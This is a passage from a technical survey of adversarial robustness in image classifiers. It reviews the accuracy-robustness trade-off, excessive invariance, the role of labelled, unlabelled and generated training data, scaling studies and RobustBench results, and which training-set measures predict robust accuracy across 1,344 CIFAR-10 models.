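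Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Gradient regularisation penalises the slope of the loss at each training image, and locally linear regularisation penalises its curvature within the budget. Standard adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training all train on attacked images. Robust self-training sums the losses on the original and the attacked image. It comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), but Yang and colleagues used it without the original version's unlabelled images. The results are for CIFAR-10, and the number after TRADES is the weight 1/λ.

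| Training method | Local constant | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Generalisation gap | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% | 16.3 | 49.9 |
| Robust self-training | 23.8 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 15.9 | 43.5 |
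| TRADES, 1 | 28.0 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 14.8 | 44.6 |
| TRADES, 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 14.5 | 42.7 |

The three methods that train on attacked images cut the local constant by a factor of 15 to 33 and lost 9 to 10 points of test accuracy. They also had much larger gaps between training and test results. The adversarially trained network, for example, resisted PGD on 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images. Yang and colleagues attribute the apparent trade-off between stability and accuracy to these networks' failure to generalise from training images to new ones.

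On MNIST, an easy task, whether TRADES lowered test accuracy depended on the size of the network. With TRADES at weight 6, a small convolutional network fell from 99.2% to 97.5% test accuracy. A larger one kept its accuracy (99.5% with ordinary training, 99.6% with TRADES), while its local Lipschitz constant fell from 23 to 1.4 and its accuracy under PGD rose from 86.0% to 98.7%.

The local Lipschitz constant did not determine accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with weight 1 gave nearly the same constant, but accuracy under PGD was 21% with gradient regularisation and 44% with TRADES. On Restricted ImageNet, a TRADES network with a constant of 2,145 kept 80% accuracy, while a gradient-regularised network with a constant of 887 kept 62%. The constant does not account for the score margin, which may explain these results.

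Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gaps. On SVHN, with TRADES at weight 3, it cut the robust gap from 33 points to 8 and raised accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Test accuracy rose to 94.1%, still below the 96.7% of an ordinary network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES but not adversarial training. It raised the adversarially trained network's local Lipschitz constant from 26 to 32 and slightly lowered its accuracy under PGD.

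This evidence comes from about ten networks per dataset, each trained once. The attack was also weak. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), one reviewer objected that PGD with only ten steps cannot represent true robustness, but accepted the appendix's repeat of the experiments with a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn. The stronger attack lowered most of the accuracies by one to five points. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 was for locally linear regularisation, from 22.1% to 14.6%. Another reviewer remained unconvinced that small local Lipschitz constants accompany robustness, citing exceptions like those above. A later study tested the link on 1,344 CIFAR-10 models.

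### Finding the function from finite data

The function in the theorem uses the distance to every possible input of a class, but a training set contains only a sample of them. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test set itself, and it reached 100% accuracy on those images and 99.99% under attack. This shows that a network has enough capacity to represent such a function on these 10,000 images, but the experiment doesn't measure performance on new ones.

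Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no training method can find it. Each input has d − 1 values that are randomly 1 or −1. An arbitrary rule φ assigns a label of 1 or −1 to each combination of these values. The last value is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

Inputs with different labels must differ in at least one of the large values, so they are at least 2 apart. The data are therefore r-separated with r = 1, and the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies. An accurate classifier is easy to learn because the sign of the last value gives the label. But an attacker with budget δ can set that value to zero. The classifier then needs φ to predict the label, and each training example gives φ for only one combination of the large values.

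For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses d = 23, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. If φ is a random rule, any training method is right half the time on the rest. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is therefore below 51%.

Prach and Lampert then looked for the same structure in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are directions in the space of images ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 strongest of the 3,072 directions leaves about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on what remained reached about 85% test accuracy. An attacker can easily overwrite such faint signals, so a robust network can't rely on them. Ordinary networks trained on just the 16 strongest directions, which contain 72% of the variance, fitted at least 99% of the training images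 but reached only about 43% test accuracy.

The next set of images combined these 16 directions with the faint ones and left out directions 17 to 512. An ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy on these images. Robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

CIFAR-10 therefore contains features similar to the weak ones Tsipras and colleagues describe. Prach and Lampert nevertheless doubt that an unavoidable trade-off explains the poor results on images, because people recognise images accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that models outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

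The architecture does not seem to be the obstacle either. Prach and Lampert built a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 and trained it with two different loss functions. It reached 93.2% test accuracy with one and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with the other. Another such network fitted the training images with almost perfect certified accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 1, but did much worse on test images at every budget. Performance depended mainly on the amount of training data, and certified accuracy rose by about five points with each doubling.

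Recent results suggest that the loss of accuracy from making a model robust is not fixed. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 analysis has a test error of 6.4%. The ordinary network that Yang and colleagues trained has almost the same test error, 6.2%, but it misclassified every attacked image. The two networks differ in much besides their training method, so the comparison does not rule out a loss of accuracy from robustness.

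Theory published in 2026 leaves open whether stability reduces accuracy. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the trade-off as a theorem about some distributions. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on the result that, as the budget ε shrinks to zero, adversarial training converges to a classifier with the lowest possible test error and, if there are several, to one with the shortest boundary between classes. The paper adds guarantees for finite data under certain assumptions, but the limit at zero does not show how accuracy changes at ε = 8/255. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), which studies data with misleading correlations, finds that the separability of features plays a critical role. It relies mainly on synthetic data because separability is hard to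 measure in real images.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on Lipschitz networks, lists two practical requirements for robustness guarantees: a method for producing networks with a known Lipschitz constant, and a way to make their certificates large enough to be useful.

### Models that are too stable

All of these results count a changed answer within the budget as a mistake, but if the perturbation changes the input's true class, keeping the old answer is the mistake. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. The classifier that answers "frog" to every image is the extreme case, since it misclassifies every image of another class.

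Nearly perfect classifiers can have the same weakness. On the concentric-spheres task of Gilmer and colleagues, Jacobsen and colleagues used a classifier that ignores ten of the 500 coordinates and still has a test accuracy close to 100%. But an attacker can enlarge the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it lies on the outer one, without changing the classifier's output.

MNIST networks that threshold their pixels have a similar weakness, since two images that a person reads as different digits can become identical after thresholding. Ordinary training can also make networks too stable. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss.

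Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often an attack within a standard budget changes the label people give an image. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit as far towards it as the budget permitted. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered images. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

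| ℓ∞ budget | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The guarantee of Yang and colleagues relies on the separation between existing images, which does not determine what the images between them show. On MNIST their r is 0.37, so their theorem covers a budget of 0.3, and the classifier in the proof would keep its answer on every image altered at that budget. The people in the study judged that the digit had changed in 21% of the altered images, so by their judgement the classifier would be wrong on those.

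Certified defences have the same problem. One came with a proof that the model still gives the correct label to at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. The proof is valid, but it assumes that changes of this size never alter the correct label. On 100 images altered by a program within this budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave on only 63%. On images altered by hand, it matched them on 12%.

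More robust models did worse on these images. On the program's successful alterations at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training budget grew. The series is stronger evidence than the comparison at 0.3, because that comparison used only about 21 images and the undefended network had also been wrong on every successful ℓ∞ example in the 2019 study.

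Such networks can still do well on ordinary test images because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and ambiguous shapes between two digits hardly occur. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, but networks trained for large attack budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

On CIFAR-10, the assumption that labels stay fixed seems safer at the usual budget of 8/255 but fails at larger ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, and they warn that defences designed for a budget of 32/255 may already be too stable.

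## Training for stability without labels

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, few networks are too stable. Far more are unstable on new images, even after adversarial training has made them very stable on their training images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) describes a wide convolutional network that fitted its whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack. Its test accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one.

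Adversarial training checks a network's answers only within the attack budget of each training image, and these neighbourhoods are small. The average CIFAR-10 training image is about 15 times the budget away from the nearest image in another class. A new photograph will rarely fall inside one of these neighbourhoods, so the network's stability around it depends on what the network has learned about images in general.

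### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt and colleagues studied this problem in a task simple enough to solve exactly. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates. The learner does not know the vector θ, which has length √d.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, and σ is 5, so the noise in each value is five times as large as the signal. A learner with one labelled example (x₁, y₁) can use w = y₁x₁ as its weights and predict the sign of w·x. On a new input of class 1, w·x averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the test error is about 0.004%.

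An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is large because most of each weight is noise from the single training example. The attack lowers a typical score of 10,000 by about 20,300, so it nearly always succeeds. At the training example x₁, the score is the sum of the squared values of x₁, about 260,000. The same attack hardly matters there, so the classifier is stable at x₁ even though it is unstable at almost every other input.

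Averaging y·x over more labelled examples removes noise from the weights:

| Labelled examples | Test error | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 71% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 0.4% |

The gap between the number of examples needed for low test error and for low robust error grows with the dimension d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for a test error of 1% as long as σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). For a robust error of 1% under a budget ε of up to 1/4, averaging a constant times ε²√d examples is enough. They also prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning method has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves.

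In the proof of this lower bound, the attacker shifts every input of a class by the same vector. Given the training examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector z, and from the learner's point of view new inputs of the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at z and −z. With few examples, every entry of z is smaller than ε in absolute value, so the attacker can subtract z from every input of class 1 and add it to every input of class −1. This centres both clouds at zero, so no classifier can tell them apart.

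Robust training takes fewer examples when every input value is exactly 1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one example is again enough. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, Schmidt and colleagues found that a built-in thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

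Remedies other than more data are possible in theory. Montasser (2023) shows in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* that robust learning can require methods other than picking the model with the lowest training error.

### The part of robust error that needs no labels

Labels are usually the expensive part of a dataset. Zhai and colleagues observed that much of the extra data need not have any. They start from the fact that robust error is at most test error plus instability, and then bound the test error with a standard result from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ,

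robust error ≤ instability + training error + Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Rad is the Rademacher complexity from the law of robustness for classifiers, and n is the number of labelled examples. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. But a network that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for the large networks in these experiments. Separating instability from the other terms is still useful, because a training method can reduce it on unlabelled images.

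In the Gaussian task, Zhai and colleagues prove that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to d are enough for a robust error of at most 1% at any budget up to 1/2. The learner first finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most. In the example above, the variance is 10,025 along θ and 25 in every perpendicular direction, so this direction is close to θ or −θ. The learner then uses the labelled example to choose between them. With the exact direction as its weights, the classifier has a typical score of 100 with a standard deviation of 5. An attack with budget 0.5 lowers the score by 50, which leaves it ten standard deviations above zero. The method needs more inputs than averaging labelled examples, but only one label.

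For images, Zhai and colleagues combined two losses. On labelled images they used ordinary adversarial training. On unlabelled images they attacked the network's own answer and trained it to keep that answer. They then hid most of the CIFAR-10 training labels. All the networks below faced a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255:

| Training images | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct answers that survive PGD |
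|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 labelled | 73.8% | 37.5% | 50.8% |
| 10,000 labelled, 40,000 unlabelled | 73.4% | 42.5% | 57.9% |
| The same, with a one-step attack in training | 78.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 50,000 labelled | 85.4% | 50.0% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images made the network almost as stable on its correct answers as one trained with all 50,000 labels. The two networks still differed by 7.5 points in accuracy under attack, almost entirely because the unlabelled images did not improve test accuracy. With only 5,000 labels, the unlabelled images gave a smaller gain of three points.

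The third row shows that the attack used in training matters too. Training against a one-step attack raised test accuracy by about five points but left the model with almost no resistance to a stronger attack.

### Self-training with half a million extra images

Zhai and colleagues took their unlabelled images from the CIFAR-10 training set. In the same year, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added new ones. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

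1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

Many of the labels assigned in the second step can be wrong without doing much harm. In the Gaussian task, the final weights are the average of x times its assigned label. If a third of the labels are wrong, the correct ones contribute two thirds of θ and the wrong ones subtract one third. The average then points in nearly the same direction as θ but is about a third as long, and a linear classifier's answers do not depend on the length of its weight vector. The noise in the average shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

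Carmon and colleagues prove that this works with n₀ labelled examples, where n₀ is enough for an ordinary test error of at most one third. For a robust error of 0.1%, the method needs about 288·ε²√(d/n₀) times n₀ unlabelled inputs. If every input were labelled, 4·ε²√(d/n₀) times n₀ would be enough. When d/n₀ is a million and ε is 0.25, these multiples of n₀ are 18,000 and 250. Both requirements scale with ε²√(d/n₀), so missing labels increase the number of inputs needed by a constant factor of 72.

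For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most of those images fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they used a classifier with an eleventh class, "not CIFAR-10", to pick 50,000 likely images for each of the ten. They removed any that were close to a test image. With these 500,000 extra images, the network had 89.7% test accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. A TRADES network trained without them had 84.9% and 55.4%. Ordinary self-training on the same extra images gave 96.4% test accuracy and 0% under attack, so the images improve robustness only if the network is also trained to be stable on them.

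About two thirds of this seven-point gain came from better test accuracy and the rest from greater stability. The source of the labels probably explains this. Zhai and colleagues took labels from the network they were training, so the labels could give it no new information about the classes. Carmon and colleagues took them from an ordinary classifier with about 96% accuracy, and a robust network can learn from those labels.

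Experiments on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, could measure how much the true labels helped, because 531,000 of its extra images have labels that can be hidden. The attack budget was 4/255.

| Training images | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

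The extra images raised accuracy under attack by 10.7 points, and using their true labels added only another 0.4 points. Most of the gain in this case came from stability.

On CIFAR-10, 100,000 extra unlabelled images improved robustness about half as much as 500,000 did. Mixing in irrelevant photographs reduced the benefit, but it was still noticeable when half the images were irrelevant. A network trained on 8,000 labelled images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones was more robust than one trained on all 50,000 labelled images and no unlabelled ones.

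### Generated images

Later work replaced collected photographs with generated images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image of a chosen class. That class serves as the image's label.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with different numbers of generated images. With no generated images, test accuracy was 84.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.3%. With 1 million, the figures were 91.1% and 63.4%, and with 20 million they were 92.4% and 67.3%. A larger network trained with 50 million reached 93.3% and 70.7%. The networks also differ in size and length of training, but the two trained with 1 million and 20 million images share an architecture, and both accuracies were higher with 20 million.

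Wu, Song and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that real training images were almost unnecessary. A vision transformer trained only on generated images had 94.4% test accuracy and 73.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 77.2% and 56.9% when trained only on real images.

These generators learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the method uses no photographs beyond those Schmidt and colleagues had. Its success suggests that the low robust accuracy of 2018 came at least partly from how networks learned from CIFAR-10, and not only from the dataset's small size. A result from Huang and colleagues also supports this. They trained a classifier so that its internal activations resembled those of a diffusion model, without adding any generated images. Test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.2%, and accuracy under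 AutoAttack rose from 55.3% to 57.7%.

### How far more data and computation can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

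where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. The loss is the TRADES loss on test images, and B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The fit showed that earlier networks were too large for the number of images they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.7% to 71.6%, using the same amount of training computation as the previous best network, which had 267 million parameters. The largest run used 300 million different generated images and reached 73.7%.

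The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the paper's largest run. These predictions extrapolate very far from one family of convolutional networks. The transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues has since reached 75.0% under AutoAttack with 50 million generated images and much longer training.

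The predicted plateau may be due more to the attack than to the networks. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Their average accuracy was 90.5%, assuming that they would have recognised all the other attacked images. With the help of GPT-4's answers, they judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class. Some showed a different class so clearly that the people and the network made the same mistake. Excluding those 727 images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three people from one research group are a small sample, but the result agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' earlier finding on MNIST that an attack within a standard budget can change the true class. Truth proximity therefore fails on some CIFAR-10 images even at 8/255.

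### Current results on RobustBench

On 2 April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network was the best model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In October 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking* still named their work as the state of the art. The table compares the network with some earlier entries. The last column is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one.

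| Model | Extra training images | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy | Right but flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.8% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% | 43.1% |
| TRADES, 2019 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% | 31.8% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 59.5% | 30.2% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6% |
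| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0% |

Robust accuracy rose by 20.6 points from the TRADES network to the best one. Better test accuracy accounts for 8.8 of these points and greater stability for 11.9. The networks also became larger, so the extra images don't explain the whole gain.

The 75.3% that Bunzel gives for the most robust model is its accuracy under AutoAttack alone. That model adds an operation called MeanSparse to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. RobustBench ranks it second because its accuracy fell to 73.1% under an attack that substitutes a usable gradient for that of the added operation. The transformer with 75.0% accuracy does not appear in the April list.

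The best robust model's test accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network in the table, but that network is a weak baseline because the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5%. Bunzel finds that the ten most robust models average 93.7%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifiers. He also finds that, across all the adversarially trained models on this track, accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower than that of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture.

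### Measuring stability on unlabelled images

An engineer can also measure stability on fresh images without labels, by attacking the model's own answer on each image and counting how often it changes. By the inequality between the three error rates, the rate of changed answers differs from the robust error by at most the test error. For the best network, with a measured robust error of 26.3% and a test error of 6.3%, the two rates would be within about six points of each other. However, the engineer needs labels to know the test error, and so to know how close the rates must be.

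## Which measures predict robust accuracy: a comparison of 1,344 CIFAR-10 models

Attacking a network on fresh images takes as much computation as measuring its robust error directly, so a stability measure computed from the training images would be more useful if it ranked networks by their accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues compared about ten networks per dataset but did not settle whether stability gives such a ranking, since some networks with small local Lipschitz constants were easier to attack than others with larger ones. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared measures across 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, much as Jiang and colleagues had done for ordinary training.

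### The networks and the measures

Kim and colleagues varied eight choices that engineers commonly make when they train robust networks.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18 or one of two wide ResNets, with 28 and 34 layers |
| Training method | Ordinary, adversarial training, TRADES or MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1 or 10 |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent, with or without AWP |
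| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 or 256 |
| Shifted and mirrored copies of the images | Yes or no |
| Extra images collected by Carmon and colleagues | Yes or no |
| Early stopping | Yes or no |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) shifts both the images and the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss. Ordinary training uses no attack, so the number of attack steps matters only for the other three methods, giving seven combinations of method and steps. The total is 3 × 7 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,344 networks.

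Kim and colleagues measured robust accuracy on both training and test images using ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The robust generalisation gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none did so on more than 65% of test images.

Four of the measures describe stability or the room an attacker has to overcome:

- The local Lipschitz constant is the one Yang and colleagues used, estimated with PGD.
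- The KL divergence is the largest difference PGD finds between the class probabilities at an image and at an altered copy. TRADES penalises the same quantity.
- Boundary thickness starts from an image and an attacked copy that the network classifies differently. It measures how much of the straight line between them the network spends favouring the original class by a probability difference of less than 0.75.
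- The margin is the probability of the true class minus that of its strongest rival, at the clean or the attacked image.

Other measures covered the size of the weights, the gradient of the loss, and how much the loss rises when the weights change. Kim and colleagues computed all of them on the training images, because theoretical bounds on the gap also use only training data. This is a harder test than the one Yang and colleagues used, since a network can be much more stable at its training images than at new ones.

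### Kendall's τ and pooled groups

Kim and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation τ to compare a measure with robust accuracy. A pair of models scores +1 if the model with the higher value of the measure also has the higher robust accuracy, and −1 if it has the lower. τ is the average score over all pairs.

For example, four networks might have local constants of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and robust accuracies of 50%, 52%, 40% and 30%. Only one of the six pairs, the first two networks, has the same order on both measures. The other five have opposite orders, so τ is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of −0.40 means that the network with the smaller constant is more robust in 70% of pairs. Random guessing would pick the more robust network in 50% of pairs.

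A single τ over all the networks can mislead. Suppose three adversarially trained networks have constants of 10, 20 and 30 and robust accuracies of 40%, 45% and 50%, while three ordinary ones have constants of 100, 110 and 120 and accuracies of 0%, 1% and 2%. Within each group a larger constant goes with higher accuracy, and τ is 1. Pooling the groups adds nine pairs in which the larger constant goes with lower accuracy, and τ drops to (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) raises a similar concern, that τ does not show which training choices produced the ranking.

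In the networks of Kim and colleagues, the product of the layers' weight norms had a τ of 0.18 with the robust gap over all networks, and an average τ of 0.37 among networks of the same architecture. The logarithm of the product ranges from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from about 140 to 200 for the 28-layer wide ResNet, so pooling all the networks mostly compares architectures.

Jiang and colleagues had dealt with this by changing one training choice at a time, computing τ over its options, and averaging over all settings of the other choices. On the robust networks, the standard deviations of τ were often larger than these averages. Part of that spread arises because some choices have few options. The number of attack steps, for example, has only two, which give one pair, so each τ is either 1 or −1. Kim and colleagues therefore also held one choice fixed, computed τ over all the networks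 that shared it, and averaged over its options.

With the training method fixed in this way, the average τ between the local Lipschitz constant and test robust accuracy was −0.45, compared with −0.40 over all networks. The correlation therefore does not come only from the difference between ordinary and adversarial training.

### Robust accuracy and the robust gap

Kim and colleagues chose the robust generalisation gap as their main target and put the results for test robust accuracy in an appendix. The results for the same measures differ greatly between the two targets. The last column includes only networks with an average loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the true class, so this limit removes networks that barely fit the attacked images.

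| Measure, on training images | τ with test robust accuracy | τ with robust gap | τ with robust gap, weakly fitted networks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, clean to attacked | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.40 | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Boundary thickness | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| Norm of the loss gradient at the clean image | −0.17 | −0.42 | −0.63 |
| Average margin on attacked images | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
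| Average loss on attacked images | −0.58 | −0.78 | −0.76 |
| Inverse square of the 10th-percentile margin on attacked images | 0.61 | 0.35 | −0.01 |

In the first column, networks whose outputs change less within the attack budget tend to be more accurate on new images under attack. The two direct measures of stability rank 70% to 73% of pairs of networks correctly.

The second column seems to show the opposite, since more stable networks tend to have larger gaps. But the gap is the difference between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set, so a network can have a small gap because both accuracies are low. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a robust gap of zero because PGD fooled it on every image, while their far more robust adversarially trained network had a gap of 50 points. Choosing between the two by smallest gap would therefore select the less robust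 network.

When the weakly fitted networks are excluded, the correlation between the local Lipschitz constant and the gap disappears (0.04). According to Kim and colleagues, Yang and colleagues had suggested, based on fewer than 20 models, that local Lipschitzness might harm robust generalisation in neural networks. Kim and colleagues found no such harm in the larger set and concluded that the constant predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap.

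The margin on attacked training images has the strongest correlation with the gap (0.79), but this correlation follows almost directly from the definitions. A network with a large margin on those images classifies almost all of them correctly, so its training accuracy under attack, the first term of the gap, is close to 100%. No network exceeded 65% accuracy on attacked test images, so such a network must have a gap of at least about 35 points. The correlation therefore does little to explain test accuracy.

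Boundary thickness tracked the gap well among networks with standard adversarial training, the setting its inventors had studied, but poorly once the set also included networks trained with TRADES and MART.

### Robust overfitting

The networks with the largest gaps are usually those that trained for too long. In ordinary training, test error tends to keep falling or level off as training continues. In adversarial training, robust test error can rise while robust training error keeps falling, which is called robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports this for a CIFAR-10 network trained against ten-step PGD at 8/255. Its robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

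The same paper found it on every dataset it tried. The lowest and final robust test errors were:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Lowest during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, overfitting was weaker with smaller ℓ2 budgets, where robust error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%. TRADES also overfitted, and its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% in a rerun. Much of its advantage over plain adversarial training had therefore come from keeping an early version of the network. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached the same 43% robust error as TRADES. Weight penalties and most kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping.

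In Kim and colleagues' table, larger gradients go with smaller gaps, whereas Novak and colleagues had found that larger Jacobians went with larger gaps among ordinary networks with no training errors. Robust overfitting explains the difference. Kim and colleagues used the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as a network grows confident, as it did in the double descent experiments. A network that has overfitted is very confident on its training images, so its loss gradient is small there even if its scores change steeply with the input.

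Confidence probably doesn't fully explain why some measures correlate with the gap. Kim and colleagues sorted the networks into groups with nearly the same average loss on attacked training images, in steps of 0.1. Within these groups, the gradient norm still had the strongest correlation with the gap of any measure, with an average τ of −0.35. The local Lipschitz constant had an average τ of −0.11. They recommend the gradient norm as a regulariser but warn against assuming that a lower norm is better. Their correlations can't show what would happen if training increased the norm.

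### Small margins and the best networks

The measure in the last row of the table is 1/γ², where γ is the margin that 10% of attacked training images fall below. It rises with test robust accuracy, with a τ of 0.61, as high as any measure in the study. This is the opposite of what the usual reading predicts, in which a high value means a small margin and hence a fragile network.

The likely reason is that squaring γ removes its sign. An attacked image that the network gets wrong has a negative margin, so γ runs from −1 to 1. An ordinary network, wrong on nearly every attacked image with high confidence, might have γ = −0.9, and a badly overfitted one might have γ = 0.9. Both get 1/γ² = 1.2, while a network with γ = 0.1 or −0.1 gets 100. The measure is highest for networks that fit most attacked training images but have trouble with about a tenth of them.

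Kim and colleagues found that networks with an average loss between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images had high test robustness. That loss corresponds to a probability of roughly 37% to 61% for the true class. Pushing it lower widened the gap between training and test robustness. They argue that adversarial training should not aim for the largest possible margin.

The score margin predicts robustness better across images within one network than across networks. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the score margin, computed before softmax, ranks images by their input margin. The study used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, mostly from RobustBench, and estimated the input margin with FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful change. Kendall's τ between the two margins over the test images was high for all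 but two models, with a maximum of 0.86.

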